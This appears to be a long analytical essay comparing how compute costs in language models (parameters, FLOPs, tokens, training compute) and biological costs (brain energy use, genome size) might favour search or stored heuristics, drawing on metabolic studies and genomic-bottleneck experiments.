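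These routes apply to the measures of compute in different combinations today. Parameters and FLOPs per pass have a fixed budget during training, and the standard training objective penalises neither. Market selection then favours models with fewer of both, because a provider has to hold the parameters in memory and pay for the FLOPs on every token. Serial depth has a fixed budget within a pass but grows with each additional pass.

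Token use can be limited in all three ways. A provider can set a token budget, a developer can penalize token use during training, and customers who pay by the token have a reason to prefer models that write less. Without the penalty, training gives a model no incentive to use fewer tokens than its budget allows, even though its owner pays for each one.

Many providers now also let customers choose how much a model reasons before answering. One way to train this is to state the effort level in the model's input and lower the penalty per token at higher levels, so that the model learns to write more when asked for more effort. The same parameters have to support both quick answers and long deliberation, and a high penalty at low effort is unlikely to make gradient descent remove an ability that is rewarded at high effort.

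### Paying in training to save in use

Training compute limits how many adjustments gradient descent can make, so it corresponds roughly to the budget $P$ in the model by Hubinger and colleagues. The developer uses this compute before anyone uses the network, and it adds nothing to the compute needed for each token.

Setting training FLOPs, $6N\,T_{\text{train}}$, equal to FLOPs in use, $2N\,T_{\text{use}}$, gives $T_{\text{use}} = 3\,T_{\text{train}}$, so a model has used as many FLOPs in use as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. Erdil reports that the total cost of running language models has become comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases exceeds it. For an older image classifier, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites about $10^{10}$ FLOPs per image and $10^{19}$ to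 train, so the network must classify about a billion images before use catches up with training.

Developers who expect heavy use therefore have a reason to train a smaller model for longer. Up to a point, a smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on more data. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 50 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion. Training takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs for the large model and twice that for the small one. But the small model then saves 100 billion FLOPs on every token it processes, which offsets the extra training compute after 12 trillion tokens. A service with many users can process that many, but a research group that runs its model a few thousand times would use less compute overall with the large one.

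This is a form of pre-computation, but it is less clear whether it discourages search. The smaller network has less room to compare candidates within each pass, but each token of written reasoning costs half as much, so the same money buys twice as many tokens. Some of the search may therefore move from the network's layers into the text it writes.

### The nearest counterparts in an animal

An animal that uses more energy to think, or reacts too late, can itself go hungry or get eaten, which makes it less likely to pass on its genes. A neural network's developer, provider and customers pay for its compute, and those costs affect the learned algorithm only through one of the three routes. Any comparison between a biological cost and a compute cost has to account for this difference, so the table below lists who bears each cost and when. The last column states what is clear about the network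 and the question that the biological evidence has to answer.

| Compute measure | Nearest biological counterpart | Who pays | When | Does using more cost extra at the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Synapses, or the genome | Developer and provider; the animal | While the model is in memory; throughout life | Adding parameters does, using existing ones differently doesn't. For the animal, does size cost more than use? |
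| FLOPs per forward pass | Signals passing through synapses | Provider and customer; the animal | Every token; every moment | Not within a fixed architecture. Does hard thinking raise the brain's consumption? |
| Serial depth | Time between perceiving and acting | The waiting user; the animal in danger | Every answer; every encounter | Not within the layers, but each further token adds steps. When does a moment's delay matter to an animal? |
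| Tokens | Time spent deliberating | Provider and customer; the animal | During the answer; during the decision | Yes for whoever pays, and for the model only if training sets a price. Does evolution charge for each extra moment? |
| Training compute | Learning in one life, evolution, or both | Developer; the young animal, its parents or its ancestors | Before use | Yes for the developer, with no effect on later running costs. Which process sets the brain's parameters? |

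Parameters have two biological counterparts, synapses and the genome. A parameter determines how strongly a signal passes from one unit to the next, as a synapse does between neurons. It is also what the base optimizer adjusts, which in evolution is the genome. These counterparts differ enormously in size. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives an estimate of 164 trillion synapses for the human neocortex alone, more than 2,000 for each parameter of Llama 2 70B, whereas the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually.

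Even when synapses are the right match for parameters, the two differ in upkeep. Inoue and colleagues cite evidence that maintaining functional synapses uses a substantial share of the brain's energy, so an animal may gain by losing a connection it doesn't need. A developer gains nothing from a parameter that has drifted to zero unless someone removes it from the model.

### Turning synapses into FLOP/s

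The second row of the table has attracted the most attempts at an exact conversion. Carlsmith's 2020 report, which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is still a common reference point. Its main method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. A summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the steps. A neuron signals by sending electrical pulses, or spikes, along its connections. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so about $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes reach synapses each second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each one:

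$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOPs per spike at a synapse}$$

This gives between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Of that factor of 10,000, the number of synapses contributes a factor of 10, the firing rate another 10, and the arithmetic per spike 100. Better measurements can narrow the first two, but the third depends on how much of a synapse's chemistry a model can ignore and still reproduce what the brain does, which nobody knows.

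The compute estimate for the neuron itself also depends on how much detail is simulated. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) compares two standard models of how a neuron combines its inputs and fires. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about 1,200 FLOPs to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. Izhikevich's simpler model needs 13. For $10^{11}$ neurons, the detailed model takes about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s and the simple one about $10^{15}$. Both produce realistic firing patterns, so the choice depends on whether the ions matter to the task.

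Carlsmith argues that learning probably fits within the same range and that other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals, add little. Some experts he consulted disagreed. If every synapse needed an update each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one FLOP per update would mean $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is less than 10%.

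Other methods widen the range of estimates. Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina by comparing its size with that of the whole brain. An early estimate of the retina's computation gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ operations per second for the brain, while recent neural networks that predict the retina's output give $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of older estimates, includes figures of $10^{18}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, for the brain modelled at increasing levels of detail.

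More recent estimates of the brain's FLOP/s still differ. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s by assuming that neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reports typical average rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in recordings from human cortex and hippocampus. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's central figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$ FLOP/s and says that the literature has no canonical answer.

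These figures allow a comparison between a person and a language model. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, puts ordinary speech at about 200 words per minute and two tokens per word, or nearly seven tokens per second. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the brain would use as much computation per token as a transformer with 75 trillion active parameters. At the two ends of Carlsmith's range, the equivalent model would have 750 billion or 7.5 quadrillion. This comparison is too loose to show whether human thinking takes more or less computation than a model's.

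Carlsmith also warns against treating his figure as the brain's actual FLOP count. He compares the question to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. Studying the old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not that a bridge needs that many, and the steel bridge has no clear equivalent in bricks. The figure also leaves a gap in the argument about search. Because the calculation multiplies by an average firing rate, it describes a typical second of brain activity and doesn't show whether a second of hard planning uses more compute. Measurements of the brain's energy use, covered in the next section, bear on that much more directly.

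### Why energy per operation compares hardware

Brains and computers both use energy, but comparing them in joules doesn't avoid these difficulties. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, against about 10 watts for the brain. Sandberg replied that it is a mistake to assume a human and a machine need the same energy for a cognitive task. Sorting a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, because the person uses slow, general-purpose mental steps. The brain shows that a mind can run on about 10 watts, but we can't infer from this how much power another design would need.

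The newer comparisons are much closer. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's estimated synaptic operations by its power of about 20 watts, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in his survey fall below that range, though some that use low-precision numbers reach it. Per word, however, the language models he examined used less energy on commercial chips than the brain, which spends about 6 joules on each word when a person speaks at the usual rate. The models use so little because they answer many users at once, which spreads the energy of reading the parameters from memory across those users. That saving depends on the number of simultaneous users rather than on the model's own computation.

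The energy per operation also doesn't determine which algorithm a pressure to save energy would favour. Suppose a search needs $10^{12}$ operations to choose an action and a heuristic needs $10^9$. On any chip or brain where each operation takes the same energy, the search uses a thousand times as much energy as the heuristic. A more efficient machine reduces both amounts in the same proportion. It can still make search worthwhile, because the extra energy may be trivial next to the value of a better choice, but then the calculation has to include that benefit.

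Hardware changes the ranking of algorithms when some operations use more energy than others. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules on modern hardware, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times more (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*). A program that fetches one stored answer could therefore use more energy than one that does 50,000 additions on numbers it already has. A lookup table uses most of its energy on fetching, so it loses some of its advantage over search. This makes little difference inside an ordinary transformer, which reads all its active parameters whichever algorithm they implement.

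Spiking networks imitate the brain by sending signals only when a unit fires, and are said to use less energy than ordinary networks. Many earlier studies of this claim compared networks of equal size, although networks of equal size can differ in what they can compute. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) instead matches the two types on a theoretical measure of capability, and finds that which one uses less energy depends on the network's width and depth and on how often its units fire.

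The link between parameters and energy also depends on the hardware. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, calculates the minimum energy needed by a network built as a physical system, for instance from elastic parts. Running it would take energy in proportion to the width of its widest layer, regardless of how many parameters it had, but writing the parameters during training would take energy for each one. Today's models don't run on such machines. On current chips, moving data uses most of the energy, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that in the brain, too, sending signals along axons, the fibres between neurons, takes a lot of energy compared with local computation. Pressure to save energy may therefore have affected the brain's wiring more than the number of steps in a thought.

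## Does the brain's energy cost penalise size more than thinking time?

Physiologists have measured how much energy a brain uses per neuron and how much its energy use rises during concentration. These two quantities determine whether food shortages discouraged long deliberation or mainly limited brain size.

### The energy cost of a neuron

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimated how much energy a neuron uses by combining published measurements of glucose uptake and neuron counts for the mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. Glucose supplies almost all of the brain's energy, and its uptake was measured in awake, resting animals. The neuron counts came from a method that breaks brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the neurons' nuclei and counts a sample under a microscope.

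A human brain has 1,213 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and uses 1,264 times as much glucose. Across all six species, glucose use per neuron varies by only 40%, with the macaque lowest and the squirrel highest, and the mouse and human values differ by about 5%. The variation doesn't follow brain size or neuron size. On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kcal a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain use about 516 kcal. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, despite making up 2% of its mass, simply because it has so many neurons.

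Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy consumption rises as its volume to the power 0.86, so a brain with twice the volume uses about 1.8 times as much energy. Using older data on how densely neurons are packed, he estimated that energy use per neuron rises with brain size, by 12% to 48% for a tenfold increase in the volume of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

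Herculano-Houzel took her glucose figures from Karbowski's own compilation, so the two disagree about neuron counts, not energy use. Karbowski assumed that neuron density falls with brain size at the same rate in all mammals. In the newer counts, it falls steeply in rodents and much less in primates, which undermines his estimate. Data from six species in two groups of mammals can't rule out a modest rise in energy per neuron with brain size, but any rise would mean that large brains use even more energy.

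A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds about 80% of its neurons. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex use about 249 kcal a day, nearly half the brain's total. Synapses, the closest match to a network's parameters, each use less energy in a larger cortex, whereas a transformer's energy use per parameter does not fall with size in this way. Karbowski calculates that energy per synapse falls as volume to the power −0.15, so a cortex 100 times larger uses about half as much per synapse.

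Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain has about 30 billion neurons and uses 180 kcal a day. Orangutans feed for four to five hours a day, and in months when fruit is scarce they take in at most about 1,800 kcal and lose weight. Doubling the neurons would require another 180 kcal, a tenth of that intake. She suggests that our ancestors could support their larger brains only once they had learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

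### The energy cost of an hour's thought

Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest. Directly measuring how much fuel a living person's brain uses is highly invasive, so researchers measure it indirectly. In positron emission tomography (PET), they inject a radioactive relative of glucose that cells absorb but can't fully break down, and a scanner detects where it builds up. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen. Researchers compare scans made during a task with scans made at rest.

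Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* presents the 5% as the result of compiling such studies, but the review itself cites a single earlier article for the figure. In *Two views of brain function* (2010), Raichle wrote that the extra consumption during a task is often less than 5%. He illustrated this with changes in blood flow to particular regions, visible only after averaging over several people, and added that such changes rarely alter the consumption of the whole brain. So 5% is probably an overestimate of the whole brain's extra consumption during most tasks.

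According to the British Psychological Society's *The restless brain*, Louis Sokoloff and Seymour Kety used a nitrous oxide technique in the 1950s to compare students at rest with students doing mental arithmetic. They found that the students' brains were equally active metabolically.

Some measurements give higher local figures. Herculano-Houzel cites work in which visual stimulation raised the production of ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, by 8 to 12% in the visual cortex. Touch raised the metabolic rate of the corresponding area by 5%. The size of the increase also depends on what is measured. When a region becomes active, its glucose use rises by more than its oxygen use, so some of the extra glucose is broken down without oxygen. This yields only 2 molecules of ATP per glucose molecule, compared with 30 to 32 when oxygen is used. A 5% rise in glucose use can therefore mean a smaller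 rise in usable energy.

The tasks in these studies range from watching a checkerboard pattern to remembering, using language and solving complex problems. Jamadar and colleagues report that energy use depends on how many brain networks a task recruits, so seeing uses less energy than reading or social reasoning. Signalling uses up to 67% more energy in the most recently expanded regions, which support the more complex tasks, than in the older sensory and motor regions.

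The question about search calls for a comparison between planning an action and performing the same action from habit, which none of these tasks isolates. The closest evidence in the review comes from an experiment with easy and hard versions of one demanding task. Glucose use and communication between brain regions became more closely linked when people went from rest to the easy version, and the link changed little more when the task got harder. This is indirect evidence about total energy use, but it suggests that thinking harder takes less additional energy than starting to think.

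### Thirty to one

Nobody concentrates for sixteen hours a day, but someone who did would use about this much extra energy:

$$516 \times 0.05 \times \frac{16}{24} \approx 17 \text{ kcal}$$

Doubling the number of neurons would add 516 kcal, thirty times as much. The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions.

| Change to a human brain | Extra energy per day |
|---|---|
| One hour of effortful thought | about 1 kcal |
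| One billion more neurons of the average kind | 6 kcal |
| Sixteen hours of effortful thought | 17 kcal |
| Sixteen hours, if the whole brain's use rose by 12% | 41 kcal |
| Twice as many neurons in the cortex | 249 kcal |
| Twice as many neurons throughout the brain | 516 kcal |

Even if the highest local figure applied to the entire brain, hard thought would add far less to its energy use than greater size would. The starting value of 516 kcal may be too high, since Jamadar and colleagues put the brain's power at about 17 watts, or roughly 350 kcal a day. But a lower baseline reduces both amounts in proportion, so the ratio stays at thirty to one. Sixteen hours of hard thought adds as much to the brain's energy use as 3% more neurons would.

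Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the review, told Quanta Magazine that the 5% increase still matters. Twenty days of constant focus would use an extra day's worth of brain energy, which could determine whether someone short of food survives. He thinks mental fatigue evolved to prevent this extra energy use. If he is right, natural selection did penalise thinking, by making it unpleasant.

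But 17 kcal is less than 1% of the roughly 2,600 kcal a day implied by the brain's 20% share, and a good plan can easily gain more energy than that. A minute's walking uses more energy than an hour of extra concentration. Jamadar and colleagues note that people spend longer planning when an action will take physical effort, which makes sense if thinking uses little energy and moving uses a lot. Fatigue might also have evolved for another reason, such as to stop one task from occupying the brain for too long. So there may be a penalty on deliberation, but deliberation seems to use too little energy to explain a strong one.

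### Why a resting brain uses so much

According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, researchers in the first decade of brain imaging widely believed that signalling between neurons used only a few per cent of the brain's energy. They therefore didn't treat the brain's high energy consumption at rest as a sign of neural activity.

Later estimates reversed this. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, uses about 70% of its energy on signalling, including 49% on transmission at synapses and 9% on electrical spikes, according to the budget that Jamadar and colleagues report. Another 20% goes to maintaining the voltage that keeps neurons ready to fire, and 11% to general housekeeping. White matter, the long insulated fibres between regions, uses only 18% on signalling.

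In *The restless brain*, an essay with the same title as the Society's article, Raichle (2015) gives a similar range of 60 to 80% for signalling in the whole brain, but advises caution. Most electrical activity in the cortex consists of small voltage changes that never trigger a spike. Neurons also constantly replace their proteins, some within minutes, and he thinks estimates probably understate the energy this uses.

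Thinking can add little to the brain's energy use even if signalling uses the most energy, because most signalling continues whether or not a person is thinking hard. During a task, energy use rises in the regions the task needs and falls in the default mode network, a group of regions that is active when people daydream or imagine the future. The shift reverses after the task. Total energy use hardly changes because the decrease offsets much of the increase.

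This complicates the 5% figure, because someone lying quietly in a scanner may be planning dinner. If resting people also search, the figure partly compares two kinds of search and tells us less about how much energy search uses. Raichle gives a reason to think this effect is small. The coordinated patterns of resting activity persist under anaesthesia and in early sleep, so they probably don't arise mainly from conscious daydreaming.

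The baseline is also hard to reduce. Herculano-Houzel reports that anaesthesia lowers the brain's glucose or oxygen use by about 45%, and she thinks neurons in a waking brain operate close to the limit of their energy supply. While an animal needs to stay alert, it can't save energy between decisions by switching off the neurons it uses for planning.

### How scarcity may have shaped the code

If an extra minute of thought uses little energy, that may be because natural selection made the brain's neural code energy-efficient. Low energy use therefore doesn't show that energy had little influence on how brains think.

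Neurons fire far less than they could. According to Quanta Magazine, a neuron could in theory fire 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at 250, but the average rate is about 4. A spike that reaches a synapse triggers the release of a chemical signal only about 20% of the time. Padamsey attributes these numbers to evolution, which appears to have maximised information per molecule of ATP. By that measure, the best rate is below 10 spikes a second.

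Brains also use sparse codes, in which a small proportion of neurons carry the message at any time. Jamadar and colleagues connect this to the energy used by long-range signals, which is up to 35 times that used by computation within local circuits. Karbowski found from scaling data that energy use per synapse falls in larger brains. He inferred that a smaller share of their synapses is active at any moment, and suggested that neurons' high energy use helped push large brains towards sparse codes.

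Sparse codes may restrict parallel search more than serial search. If energy limits how many neurons can be highly active at once, evaluating hundreds of candidate plans in parallel would be hard for a brain. Examining a few plans in turn keeps fewer neurons busy for longer, and the extra minutes use little energy. Energy limits may therefore have made mental search narrow and slow without eliminating it, though nobody has measured the energy use of the two kinds of search in a way that would settle this.

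Food shortage can also change the neural code within an animal's lifetime. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of mice and recorded from neurons in their visual cortex. Excitatory currents at synapses weakened, which cut the ATP used there by 29%. A compensating change kept the neurons as excitable as before, and they fired at about the same rate. However, their voltages fluctuated more, and they responded to a 32% wider range of line orientations. The mice became worse at telling similar patterns apart. Padamsey and colleagues traced the loss of precision partly to a fall in leptin, a hormone that reflects the body's fat stores, and restored precision by supplying leptin.

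The original result came from male mice. A follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found that females adapted much less, so the response isn't general even within one species.

In these hungry mice, each operation used less energy and was less precise. Engineers do something similar when they store a network's parameters with fewer digits, and the saving applies equally to a heuristic and to a search. The experiment didn't test whether hungry animals deliberate less, but it does show that energy can affect how a brain computes even when the number of spikes stays the same.

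How tightly energy constrains the brain's design probably depends on the conditions. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that energy strongly constrains the organisation of the cortex when its blood supply is outside a certain range, and only loosely within it. If so, the constraint works partly like a fixed budget.

Haueis and Colaço (2025), in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, propose using such findings to test theories of the mind. LMU Munich's *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025) gives the example of a model that treats memories as stable chemical equilibrium states, which is unrealistic because a living brain has to use energy to stay out of equilibrium. Haueis and Colaço review existing literature and argue philosophically from it, so their study adds no new measurements of thinking.

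Haueis also says in AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy* that the energy used in thinking helps explain why attention is limited and why machine learning, which is free of biological constraints, develops differently. The extra kilocalories used in thinking seem too few to explain limited attention on their own. A limit on how many neurons can be highly active at once explains it better, and machine learning has a comparable limit in the fixed number of FLOPs per pass.

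### Are brains biased towards fast algorithms?

These measurements can also be used to test Hubinger's argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that brains favour fast algorithms because storage uses few of their resources and serial computation uses many. He also suggests that energy efficiency and speed go together, so a speed prior would be a good way to model anything that evolution selected for low energy use.

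Serial computation uses little energy in a brain, but it takes a lot of time. Another minute of concentration takes about 0.02 kilocalories. Neurons are slow compared with computer chips, so an animal has to wait for a thought that needs many successive steps. A later section covers when that delay matters.

Storing new information takes little energy beyond forming the memory if it can go into neurons the animal already has. If it needs more neurons, they use energy all day, whether or not the animal ever uses what they hold. Suppose a person could either store a large set of ready-made responses in an extra billion neurons or work out each response when needed. The extra neurons would save energy only if they spared the person more than about five and a half hours of effortful thought a day, or more than fourteen if they were cortical neurons. Nobody knows how many neurons a given set of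 habits takes up, and the main benefit of a habit is often speed, so this is only a comparison of energy use. Still, it suggests that scarce food would favour a brain that reuses a small set of neurons over one that stores many answers in separate ones.

A brain's need for energy acts much like a penalty on circuit size, and its need to decide quickly acts like a penalty on depth. A commenter on Hubinger's essay made the same distinction for artificial networks, pointing out that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed even if one is much wider. Likewise, a larger brain needs more food but not necessarily more steps to reach a decision.

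Hubinger's link between energy and speed holds when two algorithms run on the same machine and one needs fewer operations. It is weaker for the design of the machine, where saving energy can reduce speed. Thin axons use less energy per bit than thick ones but carry signals more slowly, according to LMU's account of Haueis and Colaço. Low firing rates save energy but transmit less information per second. Jamadar and colleagues cite work suggesting that a brain with much sparser resting activity would be slow to start a task, in which case part of the brain's high resting energy use makes a quick start possible.

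His conclusion that brains favour fast algorithms could still be right, since slow neurons and dangerous surroundings might be enough to produce that bias. But the energy measurements don't support it, and suggest a penalty on size instead.

### A resting brain and a dense network

A brain that uses 95% as much energy at rest as during hard thought resembles a dense neural network, which uses all its parameters on every forward pass whether it searches or follows a heuristic. In both, energy use comes mostly from having the machinery and keeping it running, and the choice of algorithm has little effect on it.

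The brain resembles a neural network more closely as a whole than in its parts. A neuron's glucose use rises in proportion to how often it fires, whereas a chip does as much computation to multiply by an inactive unit's zero as by any other number. Since the brain's total consumption stays nearly constant while activity moves between regions, it is in some ways more like a mixture-of-experts model than a dense network. A mixture-of-experts model uses the same number of parameters for each token but selects different ones.

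Written reasoning is a much worse match for human deliberation, since 5,000 tokens of it before a 500-token answer raise a model's compute elevenfold. Someone who thinks hard for ten minutes uses about 750 joules more than if they had daydreamed, when their brain would have used 15,000 anyway. A provider can use the chips to serve someone else when a model stops writing, which isn't possible with an idle person's neurons. Human deliberation therefore evolved when it added perhaps a twentieth to the energy the brain was already using, while each token of reasoning takes about as much compute as the one before. We can't infer much about whether a model would deliberate under a heavy penalty per token from the fact that people deliberate despite hunger.

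Even when search happens within a single pass and uses little extra energy, it needs circuits that can represent and compare options. If a tenth of the cortex's neurons existed only to support planning, they would use about 25 kcal a day, more than the planning itself would use in sixteen hours. The penalty on size can therefore act against either search or large stores of habits, depending on which needs more neurons.

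Search also takes up capacity that could have served other purposes, as Vendrov pointed out for networks with a fixed budget. Default mode activity falls during a task, which suggests a similar trade-off in the brain. Failing to hear a question while working out a chess move may be an example. We can't tell from the energy measurements how large this loss is.

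## Does the small size of the genome act as a description-length pressure?

Energy limits how many neurons an animal can keep running, and the genome limits how much information about their wiring it can inherit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the second limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Vendrov uses this bottleneck to explain why humans plan even though evolution penalised heavy computation. His explanation works only if a small genome favours algorithms with short descriptions and such algorithms tend to search.

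### The genome and the wiring list

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares this with a complete list of the brain's connections. He assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes 37 bits, so the list needs

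$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times larger than the genome can hold, even if every nucleotide were used only to specify the brain's wiring. Recording the strength of each connection would add a few bits per synapse. Even if each neuron could connect only to 10,000 neighbours, so that naming a target took about 13 bits, the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long.

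A genome can be large enough to specify all the connections in a small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a full table of which neuron connects to which would take at most 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds 200 million bits.

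| Animal | Bits in the genome | Bits to list the wiring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | $2 \times 10^8$ | $9 \times 10^4$ | genome about 2,000 times larger than needed |
| Mouse | about $6 \times 10^9$ | about $2 \times 10^{12}$ | genome about 360 times too small |
| Human | $6 \times 10^9$ | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | genome about 600,000 times too small |

The mouse row is a rough estimate based on Zador's figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron, the previous section's ratio of 1,213 human neurons to each mouse neuron, and Zador's remark that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal.

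A genome that can't list the connections has to encode rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Nervous systems use richer rules. Growing fibres recognise molecules on the surface of their target cells, and the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits many times. Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig their own species' type of burrow.

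### A budget or a price per bit?

Solomonoff's prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit. It is less clear that natural selection penalises extra DNA in a similar way. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours. Zador takes this variation in genome size as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, since the human genome could have been much larger. But even a genome as long as the lungfish's would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

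Extra DNA also doesn't necessarily add instructions. Natural selection has to find each useful change among random mutations and then preserve it against further mutation, which is slow. This probably limits the genome's useful information more tightly than the length of the molecule does, and it acts more like a penalty on each useful bit. Most of the genome also has no function or does something other than describe the brain's wiring. If one hundredth of it described the wiring, the description would have to fit into 60 million bits.

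Selection also pushes the other way, towards packing in as much ready-made ability as possible. Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula for the probability $p(t)$ that an animal is still alive at time $t$:

$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,[1 - \alpha(1 - c(t))]$$

Here $c(t)$ is the share of situations the animal handles correctly and $\alpha$ sets how dangerous mistakes are. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an animal that is right 94% of the time from birth has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time and never improves has a 39% chance. Within several dozen generations of their simulation, animals with high innate ability replace those that have to learn everything. They admit that the formula doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Zador's answer to a similar question is that learning is better when the environment changes too fast for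 inheritance to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to find out where the groves are.

### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used two artificial networks to test how much ability can pass through a bottleneck. The phenotype network, or p-network, does the task and represents the brain. The genomic network, or g-network, is much smaller and represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest task, and each digit represents the presence or absence of a molecular marker. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the whole p-network.

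Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The p-network starts with random connection strengths and trains briefly on the task. This inner loop stands for learning within a lifetime.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the connection strengths that the p-network has reached. It is too small to memorise them, so it has to find regularities. This outer loop stands for evolution.
3. The g-network generates a new p-network, which begins its life with those strengths, and the cycle repeats. On the simplest task it ran 500 times.

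The goal is to minimise $E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$, where $E_0$ is the p-network's error before any learning, $H$ is the information in the g-network $G$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly $H$ is penalised. In their experiments, however, Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size of the g-network and then minimised the error.

The tasks were recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), sorting small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), playing the arcade games BeamRider and Space Invaders, and making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah). Compression here means the number of p-network parameters per g-network parameter.

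| Task | Compression | Before any learning | Same network, random start | Same network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322 times | 94% correct | 10% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038 times | 79% correct | 10% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92 times | 76% correct | 10% | 89% |
| BeamRider | up to about 3,500 times | close to the trained score | about half the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah | 4.9 times | close to the final score | can't move forward | – |

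At 322-fold compression, a g-network with fewer than 2,000 parameters generates a network with 636,010. As a control, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connection strengths, which kept their distribution but destroyed their pattern. Performance fell to chance, so the g-network had captured more than the distribution.

The method also scales to large brains better than the alternatives. Pruning can remove about 90% of the connections in many trained networks with little loss, but Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a sparse wiring list for the human cortex would still take about 260 terabytes. Their scheme gives each neuron a label with just enough binary digits to tell it apart from the others, which is 37 digits for a brain of $10^{11}$ neurons.

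On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started with better performance but learned no faster than networks that started from random connection strengths. What they learned transferred to new tasks only sometimes. A g-network trained on digits made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits. But a g-network trained on CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying the full trained network did, with 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first two layers came from the earlier task, the compressed version learned faster than the direct copy. When only the last two layers were copied through the g-network, it did worse than a random start. The early layers had learned features common to many images, while the late layers had specialised in the earlier task.

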